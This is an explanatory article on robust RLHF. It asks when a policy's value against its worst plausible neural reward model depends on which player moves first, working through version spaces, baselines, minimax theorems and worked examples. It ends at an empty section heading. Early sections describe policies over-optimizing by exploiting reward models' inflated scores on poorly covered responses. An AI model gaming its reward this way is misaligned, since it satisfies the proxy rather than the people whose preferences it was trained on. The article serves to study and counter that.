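# When does the order of play matter between a policy and its worst plausible neural reward model?

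## What is the game between a policy and its worst plausible reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model to match people's preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a function (in practice a neural network) that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The theory calls the language model a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt.

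Many neural reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well but disagree on responses that nobody compared. A cautious developer can therefore train the policy against the worst reward model that still fits the data well enough. Training is then a two-player game in which one player chooses the policy to raise the score and the other chooses the reward model to lower it. If averages of plausible reward models are also plausible, it doesn't matter which player chooses first. Neural reward models generally lack this property, so the two orders can give different values and different policies.

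### Scores from comparisons

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Developers fit a reward model by searching for the network with the highest log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the choices people made in the dataset. The network is often a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

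The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, so no amount of comparison data can tell the two cases apart. This changes how one has to set up the game.

A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still be a poor target for training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The comparisons cover responses from an earlier model, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. That may include responses that were rare or absent in the data, and among those, training favours the ones whose scores are too high. An error that is small on average over the dataset can therefore be large on the responses the policy learns to produce.

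*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) considers the simplest case, which involves no language. It is a choice among a few options with random payoffs, where the data contain many trials of some options and very few of others. The option with the best estimated payoff may just have been lucky in a few trials, and more data in the same proportions may not help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with four responses in which the policy that is best under the single best-fit reward model loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every sample size above one. On the same problem, the loss of a policy trained against the worst plausible reward shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. The problem is contrived and its reward is linear, so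 the result proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

Developers already have a partial safeguard, the *KL penalty*. It lowers the policy's training objective, with some weight β, when the policy's response probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. Jiang and Xie consider it weak. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so a policy can make a rare response many times more likely and incur only a modest penalty.

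### What pessimism means here

The stronger remedy, called pessimism, lowers a score where the data leave it uncertain. Its drawback, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions even when the true value there might be high.

How much to lower the score is a matter of choice, and recent work treats the options as points on one scale. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over the possible scores of a response and imagine an adversary who may distort it, at a price. The price is a weight τ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The lowest score that the adversary can reach, price included, is

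−τ log E[e^(−r/τ)],

where E is the average over the original distribution. Suppose eight reward models out of ten score a response at 1 and the other two at 0. A very high price leaves the plain average, 0.8. At τ = 1 the formula gives about 0.70 and at τ = 0.1 about 0.16, and as the price falls to zero the result falls to the minimum, 0. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is another rule in common use.

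On this account, the pure worst case is the extreme setting, suited to someone who expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. It ignores everything about the distribution except its lowest point. Hahami and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that the minimum over a small or highly correlated group of reward models can do worse than their average. Whether the worst case is sensible therefore depends on which reward models are in the set.

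### The version space

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition of that set which works for neural networks. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first finds the best-fit reward model in a chosen class. It then keeps every reward model in the class whose log-likelihood falls short of the best by no more than a slack ζ:

R = { r in the class : log-likelihood of r ≥ log-likelihood of the best fit − ζ }.

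Zhan and colleagues call this a confidence set. Jiang and Xie use a shorter name, *version space*, for sets built on the same principle. The slack ζ sets a *likelihood threshold*, the lowest probability that a reward model may assign to the observed comparisons and still count as plausible. With ζ = 2, for instance, a reward model is plausible if it makes the data at least e^(−2) times (about 14 per cent) as probable as the best fit does.

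The slack should be large enough that the true human reward very probably remains among the plausible reward models. In the theory of FREEHAND, the slack grows with the logarithm of the number of essentially different preference models in the class, so a more flexible network needs a looser threshold. All this assumes that the class contains the true reward, which is a strong assumption for any particular network.

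In earlier work, Zhu and colleagues assumed that the score is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and treated all weights within an ellipsoid around the best-fit weights as plausible. The average of any two points in an ellipsoid is also in the ellipsoid. FREEHAND does not assume this linear form and defines the plausible set directly from the likelihood. This makes it more general, but the average of two members of the set is not guaranteed to be in the set.

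### Why a baseline is subtracted

Suppose the adversary could choose the r in R that gives the policy its lowest average score. Because the comparisons determine only differences between scores, the adversary could lower all of a plausible reward model's scores by the same amount, as far as the class permits, without changing the fit to the data. The policy would then look worse for a reason that no annotator could confirm or refute.

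In a two-response example from Zhu and colleagues, the first response scores a + b and the second scores a. Comparing them gives information about b but none about a. More comparisons therefore reduce the uncertainty about the first response's lead over the second, which is b, but the uncertainty about the first response's own score is unlimited in principle.

The cure is to measure every policy against a *baseline*, a fixed response or policy whose reward one subtracts. The payoff of the game is

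V(π, r) = (average score of π under r) − (average score of the baseline under r).

With the baseline's reward subtracted, a common shift in rewards cancels. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each comparison as the baseline, because the data cover it by construction. The baseline itself has payoff zero under every reward model, so the best worst-case payoff cannot be negative if the policy player may choose the baseline. The chosen policy therefore does at least as well as the baseline under every reward model in the version space, including the true one if it is there.

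Once r is fixed, the baseline term is a constant, so the same policy does best under r with or without it. But the term varies with r, so it can change which r the other player chooses.

With these pieces FREEHAND's objective is short:

choose π to maximise [ the minimum of V(π, r) over r in R ].

Zhan and colleagues' formulation contains no KL penalty. They acknowledge that the problem is computationally hard in general, and suggest a practical version that turns the likelihood constraint into a penalty.

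### Two orders of play

FREEHAND's objective fixes the policy first and then finds the worst reward model against it. This is the *policy-first order*, and its value is

policy-first value = max over π of min over r in R of V(π, r).

Exchanging the two operations gives the *reward-first order*. Someone fixes a reward model, the policy that does best under it follows, and the reward model is the one that makes even this best policy's payoff as low as possible:

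reward-first value = min over r in R of max over π of V(π, r).

The *order gap* is the second value minus the first. Labels in the literature don't reliably indicate the order of play. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes an objective as min-max even though the reward is the inner choice, so the policy moves first.

The gap is never negative. For any policy π and any reward model r in R,

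min over r′ of V(π, r′) ≤ V(π, r) ≤ max over π′ of V(π′, r).

The left end does not depend on r and the right end does not depend on π, so the inequality still holds when we choose the π that maximizes the left end and the r that minimizes the right end. (If no best choice exists, the same argument works with limits.) This result, called *weak duality*, holds for any payoff, with or without a KL penalty. The player who chooses second has the advantage of seeing the other's choice.

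A *saddle point* is a policy π₀ and a reward model r₀ such that no other policy does better under r₀ and no other reward model in R lowers the payoff of π₀. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, restate the standard theorem that a saddle point exists exactly when both outer optima are attained and the two values agree. The proof substitutes π₀ and r₀ into the chain of inequalities above. At a saddle point, both inequalities become equalities, so the two values agree. Conversely, if π₀ and r₀ are optimal for their own orders and the values agree, the two ends of the chain are equal, and so is everything between them.

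Even when both orders of play attain their optimal values, those values can differ. Zhang and colleagues give the payoff x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, where one player picks the number x to make it small and the other picks y to make it large. If x is chosen first, any choice except 0 lets the other player raise the payoff without limit, so the best choice is x = 0 and the value is 0. If y is chosen first, the best choice is y = 0, after which x = 1 or x = −1 brings the payoff to −1/4. The gap between the two orders is therefore 1/4. The payoff is linear in y, just as V is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the gap here comes from the minimising side.

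### The smallest failure

Two responses and two reward functions are enough to illustrate the game. Suppose a prompt has responses A and B, scored relative to a baseline response worth 0, and the network class contains just two functions. One scores A at 1 and B at 0, written (1, 0), and the other is (0, 1). People have compared A with B twice and preferred each once. Both functions assign this record the probability 0.73 × 0.27, about 0.20, so they tie for best fit and both are in the version space for any slack.

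| Reward function | Always A | A or B with equal chance | Always B | Best policy's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst of the two | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | |

In the policy-first order, a policy that gives A with probability p has expected reward p under the first function and 1 − p under the second. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2, so the value is 1/2. In the reward-first order, the policy always gives whichever response has the higher reward under the chosen function, so the value is 1. The order gap is therefore 1/2, and there is no saddle point. The order also changes the best policy, from an even mix of the two responses to always giving one of them.

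The policy-first value in the version-space game must be computed with a single reward model scoring all the responses, not by taking the lowest score of each response separately. Taking separate lowest scores is common with groups of reward models, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a form of this rule. Here the rule scores both A and B at 0, so every policy gets 0. The version-space game is less severe because no plausible reward model rates both A and B at 0.

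A policy is a set of probabilities, so it can mix A and B, but the reward player must choose one function from the class. If we add the average of the two functions, (1/2, 1/2), to the class, it becomes the new best fit because it gives the two split votes a probability of 0.25. The original pair stays plausible as long as the slack is at least 0.25. Every policy gets 1/2 under the average, so the reward-first value drops from 1 to 1/2, while the policy-first value does not change. The even-handed policy and the averaged reward then form a saddle point. The average was missing at first only because no function in the class computed it, not because the data ruled it out.

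## What must hold for the order of play not to matter?

Adding the average closed the gap in the two-response example because it let the reward player mix, as the policy player already could. Minimax theorems generalize this by giving conditions on the two players' sets and the payoff that together guarantee equal policy-first and reward-first values. The policy side meets these conditions almost automatically, but the reward side may not, and the theorems differ mainly in how much they require of it.

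### The theorems

Von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. According to *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958), it guarantees a saddle point if each player chooses from a finite-dimensional simplex and the payoff is bilinear. A simplex can represent all the probability distributions over a finite list of options, and bilinear means linear in each player's probabilities while the other's stay fixed. In our game, this would mean that the policy player picks at random from a finite list of responses and the reward player from a finite list of reward models. The policy player does this, but the reward player has to commit to one network, so the theorem covers a finite list of networks only if all their weighted averages are available too.

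Von Neumann extended the result in 1937. In the version Simons gives in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, each player chooses from a compact convex subset of Euclidean space. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and in Euclidean space it is compact if it is closed and bounded. The payoff must be continuous in both choices together, quasi-concave for the maximising player and quasi-convex for the minimising player. Here, quasi-concave means that, for every number c, the policies that earn at least c under a fixed reward model form a convex set, and quasi-convex means that the reward models that give a fixed policy at most c form a convex set. Concave functions are quasi-concave and convex functions are quasi-convex, so this version includes the concave–convex case, for which *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) gives a recent proof.

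Sion's own theorem keeps the convex sets and the two "quasi" conditions but requires only one of the sets to be compact. It also replaces continuity with two weaker conditions. The payoff must be upper semicontinuous in the policy, so that its value at a policy is never below the limit of its values at nearby policies. It must also be lower semicontinuous in the reward model, so that its value at a reward model is never above the limit of its values at nearby reward models. The two orders of play then give the same value, with suprema and infima replacing maxima and minima where no best choice exists.

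The one-sided conditions can't simply be dropped. In Sion's counterexample, both players choose a number between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if the maximiser's number is below 1/2 and the minimiser chooses 0, or if the maximiser's number is at least 1/2 and the minimiser chooses 1. Otherwise it is 1. With best play, the payoff is therefore 0 when the minimiser moves second and 1 when the maximiser does, although both "quasi" conditions hold. This matters little for neural reward models, because a network with continuous activation functions gives a payoff that varies continuously with its weights.

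Ky Fan's theorem of 1953 does without averages of reward models altogether. Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, lets the maximising player choose from any set at all. The minimising player's set must be compact and the payoff lower semicontinuous on it. In place of convexity there are two conditions on payoffs. The payoff is *convex-like* in the reward model if, for any two reward models r₁ and r₂ in R and any weight t between 0 and 1, there is some r₃ in R with

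V(π, r₃) ≤ t V(π, r₁) + (1 − t) V(π, r₂) for every policy π.

The payoff is *concave-like* in the policy if, for any two policies and any weight, some third policy earns at least the weighted average of their payoffs under every reward model. If the payoff is also *convex-like* in the reward model, both orders of play give the same value. Fan calls these properties "concave" and "convex", while Sion uses "concave-like" and "convex-like".

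Sion also states a version of Fan's theorem with the compactness and semicontinuity conditions on the maximiser's side. With finitely many prompts and responses, the set of all policies is compact and the payoff is continuous in the policy, so the version space only has to be convex-like and need not be closed or bounded. According to Simons, König in 1968 and Simons in 1971 showed that checking the convex-like condition at equal weights, t = 1/2, is enough.

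Fan gives an exact criterion as well. Suppose both sets are compact and the payoff is semicontinuous in the two directions above. Then the values agree if and only if, for every finite list of reward models r₁, …, rₙ and every finite list of policies π₁, …, πₘ, there are a reward model r₀ in R and a policy π₀ with

V(πₖ, r₀) ≤ V(π₀, rᵢ) for all i and k.

The class containing only (1, 0) and (0, 1) fails this condition when the list includes both functions and the policies "always A" and "always B". Any π₀ has a payoff of at most 1/2 under one of the functions, but r₀ must be one of the two functions, and each gives 1 to one of the listed policies. So no pair of π₀ and r₀ satisfies the inequality, as the gap of 1/2 implies. After adding (1/2, 1/2) to the class, that function and the even mix of A and B satisfy the inequality for every possible list.

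The enlarged class of three functions isn't convex-like, though. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) is (3/4, 1/4), and none of the three functions scores at most 3/4 on the first response and at most 1/4 on the second. So Fan's convex-like condition is sufficient for equal values but not necessary.

### The policy side

Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, and toss a biased coin for each prompt to decide which of them answers. The result is another policy, under which response y to prompt x has probability

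λ π₁(y | x) + (1 − λ) π₂(y | x).

A weighted mixture of two policies is also a policy, so the set of all policies is convex. Under every reward model, the mixture's expected reward is the same weighted average of the two policies' expected rewards. The baseline term does not depend on the policy, so the payoff is linear in the response probabilities. Von Neumann's first theorem needs that linearity, while later theorems need only concavity or something weaker. The set remains convex if policies are restricted to responses the reference policy could have produced, since a mixture of two such policies meets the same restriction. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this restricted class when applying Fan's theorem to exchange the order of play.

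A KL penalty makes the payoff concave in the policy, as required. For one prompt, the penalty subtracts β times the sum over responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This sum is convex in π because t log t is convex, so subtracting it makes the payoff concave. For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. "Always A" and "always B" then each have a penalty of β log 2, about 0.69β, while the even mix of the two has none. The penalty doesn't affect the condition on the reward side, because it doesn't involve r and so cancels from both sides of the convex-like inequality.

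Language models produce a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it isn't obvious that a mixture of two of them is again a model of this kind. As a probability distribution, it is. Any distribution over sequences factorises into a product of next-token probabilities, a fact on which Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, build their analysis. For a mixture, the next-token probabilities are

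P(next token | text so far) = w₁ p₁(next token | text so far) + w₂ p₂(next token | text so far),

where w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and each is proportional to the model's original weight times the probability it gave to the text so far.

Fixed weights would give the wrong distribution. Suppose one model always writes "a a" and the other always writes "b b". An even mixture writes each of these half the time. If we averaged the next-token probabilities with fixed weights of 1/2, we would get "a b" and "b a" a quarter of the time each, although neither model ever writes them. With the correct weights, a first "a" shifts all the weight to the first model, so the second token is always "a" too. This rule is Bayesian updating, and it has long been used in practice. *Beyond Word N-Grams* predicts the next word by weighting each model in a mixture by its posterior probability. *Nacrith* (2026), a text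 compressor, combines a language model with a simpler word-sequence model and updates their weights in a similar way after every token.

A single network of the same size may not be able to represent the mixture. A typical language model scores each token by the dot product of two vectors, one for the context and one for the token, and then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Yang and colleagues arrange the log-probabilities in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the vectors have dimension d, the rank of this table is at most d + 1, however powerful the rest of the network is. This limit does not apply to the logarithm of an average of two softmaxes. In the models they discuss, d was in the hundreds and the vocabulary could run to about 100,000 tokens, so a mixture's table could have a rank far above the limit, which would put the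 mixture outside the class.

They also found that the difference mattered in practice. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, a network that averaged several softmaxes reached a test perplexity of 54.4 with 22 million parameters, while a comparable ordinary network reached 57.3 with 24 million. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. These mixtures combined softmaxes within one network rather than the outputs of two separately trained networks, but a single softmax has the same difficulty representing both.

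A developer who trains one network of fixed size is therefore searching a set of policies that may not be convex, and this alone can create a gap. Suppose every weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a plausible reward, but the only available policies are "always A" and "always B". If the policy is chosen first, the reward player can hold either one to 0. If the reward is chosen first, the reward player's best choice is (1/2, 1/2), which gives a value of 1/2. The developer can remove this gap by tossing a coin to choose between the two networks, but must then store both. From here on, the policy player can use every mixture, so any remaining gap comes from the reward side.

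### Something harsher than the average

If the version space contains the average of any two of its members, it is convex-like, because the average can serve as r₃ and gives equality for every policy. Fan's condition also holds when an average is missing, as long as some plausible reward model scores every policy no higher than that average does.

The simplest neural reward model shows the difference. Give each response a feature vector x and let its score be ReLU(w·x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take four responses with these features:

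A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), d = (0, 1), c = (0, 0).

With weights w = (u, v), each between −1 and 1, A scores max(u, 0), B scores max(−u, 0), d scores max(v, 0) and c always scores 0. The baseline is c, and the data are one comparison, in which someone preferred d to c.

The best fit has v = 1 and gives this choice a probability of 0.73. With a slack of about 0.16, a reward model is plausible if it gives the choice a probability of at least 0.62, which means v ≥ 1/2. The plausible weights form a rectangle, with u from −1 to 1 and v from 1/2 to 1.

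The plausible reward functions do not form a convex set. The weights (1, 1) score A at 1 and B at 0, and the weights (−1, 1) do the reverse. The average of these two reward functions scores both responses at 1/2, which no weights can do because u can't be both positive and negative. But the midpoint of the two weight vectors, (0, 1), gives a reward function that scores A and B at 0 and d at 1. Its scores are no higher than the average's on any response, so it serves as r₃.

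The order of play can't matter here because a policy's payoff is convex in the weights w, and the constraint v ≥ 1/2 keeps the set of weights convex. The payoff is convex because it is a sum of ReLU(w·x) terms, each convex in w, with non-negative coefficients. The result then follows from Fan's theorem applied to the functions or Sion's applied to the weights. If the policy is chosen first, the worst reward for any policy has u = 0 and v = 1/2. The payoff is then half the probability of d, so the best policy always gives d and the value is 1/2. If the reward is chosen first, the best response earns the larger of |u| and v, whose minimum is also 1/2.

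The result depends on the choice of baseline. If we keep the same network, data and slack but measure policies against an even mix of A and B instead of c, every payoff drops by |u|/2, the score of that mix. The new baseline policy earns 0 under every reward model. No policy can guarantee more, because with v = 1/2 the payoffs of any policy at u = 1 and u = −1 add up to at most 0, so the policy-first value is 0. In the reward-first order, the best response earns the larger of |u|/2 and v − |u|/2. The reward player can lower this to 1/4, but no further, by setting both |u| and v to 1/2. The two orders now differ by 1/4 because subtracting |u|/2 makes the payoff of d concave in u, where it used to be convex.

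Fan's condition leaves no extra room when the baseline policy gives every response positive probability. Subtracting the right-hand side of the convex-like inequality from the left gives a linear function of the policy that must never be positive. This function equals zero at the baseline, where every payoff is zero. Because the baseline lies in the interior of the set of policies, the function must then be zero everywhere. So r₃ has to match the average exactly, up to constants that don't affect any payoff.

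This case is realistic. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the source of one response in each comparison as the baseline. If that source is a language model with a softmax output, and its sampling doesn't cut off unlikely tokens, this baseline gives every response some probability. The convex-like condition then amounts to requiring that the baseline-subtracted rewards form a convex set.

### Rival worst-case rewards

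A different kind of theorem puts no convexity condition on the reward side and looks instead at how many reward models are worst for a given policy. The version in Ricceri (2016), in *On a minimax theorem*, has three conditions when applied to this game:

- The policies form a convex set, and under each reward model the payoff is concave in the policy.
- For each policy, the payoff is lower semicontinuous in the reward model.
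- For each policy and each number c, the reward models that hold the policy to at most c form a compact set.

Under these conditions, if the policy-first and reward-first values differ, some policy has at least two distinct worst-case rewards. The second and third conditions hold whenever the version space is compact and the payoff is continuous, as with a network that has continuous activations and a closed, bounded set of plausible weights.

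The example x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy from Zhang and colleagues, where the gap was 1/4, fits the pattern because at y = 0 the minimiser has two equally good choices, x = 1 and x = −1.

A sharper statement has a short proof when the number of responses is finite. If a best policy in the policy-first order, π*, has only one worst-case reward, r*, then π* is optimal for r*, so the two form a saddle point.

Suppose instead that some policy π′ does better, so that V(π′, r*) > v. Move a little way towards it, to the policy π_ε = (1 − ε)π* + επ′, and let r_ε be a worst-case reward for π_ε. The payoff is concave in the policy, and no reward model in R holds π* below v, so

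V(π_ε, r_ε) ≥ (1 − ε) V(π*, r_ε) + ε V(π′, r_ε) ≥ (1 − ε) v + ε V(π′, r_ε).

The left-hand side is the worst-case payoff of π_ε, which can't exceed v because π* is a best policy. So V(π′, r_ε) ≤ v for every positive ε.

The version space is compact, so as ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of the r_ε converges to a reward model r₀ in R. The payoff is continuous, so r₀ is a worst-case reward for π*. That worst-case reward is unique, so r₀ = r*. But then V(π′, r*) ≤ v, which contradicts the choice of π′.

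Convexity on the reward side now looks like one way among others to ensure that each policy has a single worst-case reward. Ricceri (2021), in *A more complete version of a minimax theorem*, derives classical minimax theorems along these lines. If the payoff is convex in the reward player's choice, adding a small strictly convex term leaves every policy with only one worst-case reward, so the order of play doesn't matter in the modified game. A small enough term couldn't have closed an existing gap between the values under the two orders of play, so the original game had no gap either.

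"Distinct" has to mean distinct as functions. Swapping two hidden units of a network along with their connections changes the weight vector but no scores. So does doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it. If we counted weight vectors, almost every policy would have rivals, and the theorem would be true but useless. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt should also count as one, since subtracting the baseline cancels the constant.

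Finding a rival does not prove a gap. In the ReLU example with baseline c, the best policy always gives d. Its worst-case rewards are all those with v = 1/2, whatever u is, because a policy that never gives A or B is unaffected by their scores. There are infinitely many such functions, yet the values are equal. Such ties are to be expected whenever the policy never gives some of the responses. They should be less common with a KL penalty, which usually keeps the probability of every response above zero.

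By the standard saddle-point theorem, the two orders of play give the same value exactly when π* is optimal for at least one of its worst-case rewards, provided each order has a best choice. In the ReLU example, u = 0 and v = 1/2 meets this condition. In the original two-function example, the even mix has (1, 0) and (0, 1) as worst-case rewards and is optimal for neither.

The test is hard to carry out with certainty on a real network. Zhang and colleagues point out that even finding the second player's best reply to a fixed choice is NP-hard in general nonconvex games, so no efficient method is known or expected. A search that returns the same reward model from many starting points is evidence that there are no rivals, but not proof.

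### Two curves

The order of play can still matter under a middle condition such as a version space in one connected piece, where the reward player can move gradually from any plausible reward model to any other. Two curves of rewards for responses A and B show this. Let an angle θ run from 0 to 90 degrees, with the baseline worth 0.

| | Rewards (cos θ, sin θ) | Rewards (1 − sin θ, 1 − cos θ) |
|---|---|---|
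| At θ = 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| At θ = 45° | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.293, 0.293) |
| At θ = 90° | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Policy-first value | 0.5 | 0.293 |
| Reward-first value | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| Worst-case rewards for the even mix | θ = 0° and θ = 90° | θ = 45° only |

Both curves are connected and join the two functions from the earlier example. Neither is convex, because neither contains the midpoint of the ends, (1/2, 1/2). The first curve bulges away from the origin and the second bulges towards it.

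On the first curve, a policy that gives A with probability p earns p cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ. This is lowest at one of the two ends, where it equals p or 1 − p, so a reward player who moves second picks an end. The best policy is therefore the even mix, and the policy-first value is 1/2. If the reward player moves first, choosing either end would give one response a score of 1, so the best choice is the middle, where both responses score 0.707. The gap between the two values is about 0.207.

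On the second curve the policy earns 1 − p sin θ − (1 − p) cos θ. The worst angle now lies inside the range, and the payoff there is 1 − √(p² + (1 − p)²), which is highest at p = 1/2. This even mix earns 0.293 in the worst case and has a single worst-case reward, at 45 degrees, so by the argument above there is a saddle point. Fan's condition also implies a saddle point, because both scores are convex functions of θ on this range. Each score at a weighted average of two angles is therefore no higher than the same weighted average of that score at the two angles.

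Connectedness is therefore not enough for equal values, and convexity is not necessary. Comparisons between A and B could not distinguish the two cases, because the score of A minus the score of B is cos θ − sin θ on both curves. At every angle, the two reward functions therefore give any such comparison the same probability. The curves differ only in how A and B score relative to the baseline.

If the baseline mixed A and B equally, even that difference would disappear. The payoff on either curve would be (p − 1/2)(cos θ − sin θ), and the value would be 0 in both orders of play.

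Some minimax theorems replace convexity with connectedness, but they require it of a different set. When one prompt has only two possible responses, a policy is a single number p, and a theorem in *Minimax theorems in a fully non-convex setting* (Ricceri, 2018) applies. For a continuous payoff that is linear or concave in p, both orders of play give the same value if, for each p and each level c, the reward models that give the policy a payoff below c form one connected piece. On the second curve, these reward models always form a single arc. On the first, those that give the even mix a payoff below 0.6 lie within about 13 degrees of one end or the other, so they form two separate pieces.

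With three or more responses, checking one policy at a time no longer suffices. In Ricceri's (2012) *A strict minimax inequality criterion and some of its consequences*, the minimiser chooses a point on a circle of radius 1, the maximiser chooses a point in the disc it encloses, and the payoff is the dot product of the two. The disc has two dimensions, like the set of policies over three responses. Against any single point of the disc, the points of the circle that keep the payoff below a given level form one connected piece, if there are any. Yet the value is 0 if the maximiser moves first and 1 if the minimiser does. The general theorems that Simons collects require the points to form one connected piece even when they must keep the payoff low against several of the maximiser's choices at once. The circle does not meet this condition, because the points that keep the payoff to at most 1/2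 against both the top and the bottom of the disc form two separate arcs, one on the left and one on the right.

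## Where does the nonconvexity of a neural version space come from?

A version space could fail to contain the averages of its members because of the network's weights, the likelihood that sets the threshold, or the set of functions that a network of the given size can compute. The weights have no effect on either value of the game, even though training a neural network is a nonconvex problem in them. The usual likelihood is convex in the scores. The nonconvexity therefore comes from the set of functions, with one exception for data with label errors.

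### Weights and functions

Suppose a linear reward has a single feature, with value 1 for response A and 0 for the baseline response B, so A scores s and B scores 0. Let s = uv, where the weights u and v are each between −1 and 1. Someone has preferred A to B once, and a reward model is plausible if it gives this choice a probability of at least 0.62, which means uv ≥ 1/2.

The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give s = 1. Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives s = 0 and a probability of 0.5, which is too low. The plausible weights form two disconnected regions, one where u and v are both positive and one where both are negative. The plausible functions, however, are the values of s from 1/2 to 1, which form a convex set. A policy that gives A with probability p has payoff ps, and the value is 1/2 in both orders of play.

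The same holds for any network, because the payoff V(π, r) depends only on the network's scores. Many weight vectors may compute the same function, but these duplicates don't change the minimum payoff. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, also distinguish between weights and the functions they compute, for a wide class of games between neural networks. The payoff is not convex in the weights, but it is convex in the functions or distributions that the weights produce. They add that the set of functions may not be convex, so the classical theorems still don't apply directly.

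A convex set of weights doesn't guarantee a convex set of functions either. In the earlier ReLU example, the plausible weights formed a rectangle, yet the average of two plausible reward functions was not in the set of plausible reward functions.

### Averaging preserves the fit

For one comparison, let z be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss, or negative log-likelihood, is

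−log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

Its second derivative is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is always positive, so the loss is convex in z. Averaging two reward models also averages their values of z, because z is a difference of scores. If L(r) is the total loss over all comparisons, then

L(t r₁ + (1 − t) r₂) ≤ t L(r₁) + (1 − t) L(r₂).

When r₁ and r₂ both meet the threshold, the right-hand side does too, and so does the averaged reward. For instance, suppose one reward model has z = 0 on a comparison and another has z = 4. Their losses are 0.69 and 0.02, with a mean of 0.36. The averaged reward has z = 2 and a loss of 0.13.

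This assumes that the threshold is still the one computed from the original class. Adding an average to the class can raise the best fit, as in the two-response example, and a threshold recomputed from the new best fit might exclude some of the old reward models. With a fixed threshold, the average always passes, so it can fall outside the version space only if no network of the given size represents it.

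The argument also requires that fit be measured by likelihood. It fails if a developer counts correct rankings instead. For example, on three comparisons, score differences of (1, 1, −10) and (−10, 1, 1) each rank two pairs correctly, but their average, (−4.5, 1, −4.5), ranks only one correctly.

### The exception for label errors

Annotators make mistakes and disagree with one another. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, a study of reward models with averaged weights, cite an agreement rate of 72.6 per cent among the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. A developer might therefore assume that each recorded choice has a 10 per cent chance of being the reverse of what the annotator's preferences implied. The probability of the recorded choice is then 0.9σ(z) + 0.1(1 − σ(z)), and the loss is

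−log(0.1 + 0.8σ(z)).

However strongly a reward model contradicts a label, this loss stays below log 10, about 2.3. A convex function that falls as z rises can't have such a ceiling, because it must grow without limit as z goes to minus infinity. With two comparisons, the failure looks like this:

| Score differences | Total Bradley–Terry loss | Total loss with 10% label errors |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −10) | 10.7 | 3.0 |
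| (−10, 0) | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| Midpoint, (−5, −5) | 10.0 | 4.5 |

Under the ordinary loss, the midpoint fits slightly better than either end. Under the other loss, each end incurs nearly the maximum loss on one comparison and is neutral on the other comparison, while the midpoint incurs nearly the maximum on both. If the two ends fit best in their class and the slack is below 1.5, the midpoint is implausible even when the network can compute it.

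The loss is nonconvex only where a reward model strongly contradicts a label. Differentiating twice shows that the loss is convex wherever σ(z) is at least 1/4, or z is at least about −1.1. If every plausible reward model stays in that range on every comparison, the averaging argument still holds. However, labels that a good reward model strongly contradicts are the main reason to allow for errors.

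Label smoothing, another proposal for noisy preferences that Ramé and colleagues mention, avoids the problem. With the same 10 per cent, its usual loss is 0.9 times −log σ(z) plus 0.1 times −log σ(−z), which is convex because both terms are. But this loss is not derived from the likelihood of the recorded choices under the error model, so it would need a separate proof that the true reward probably meets the threshold.

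### What a network of fixed size can compute

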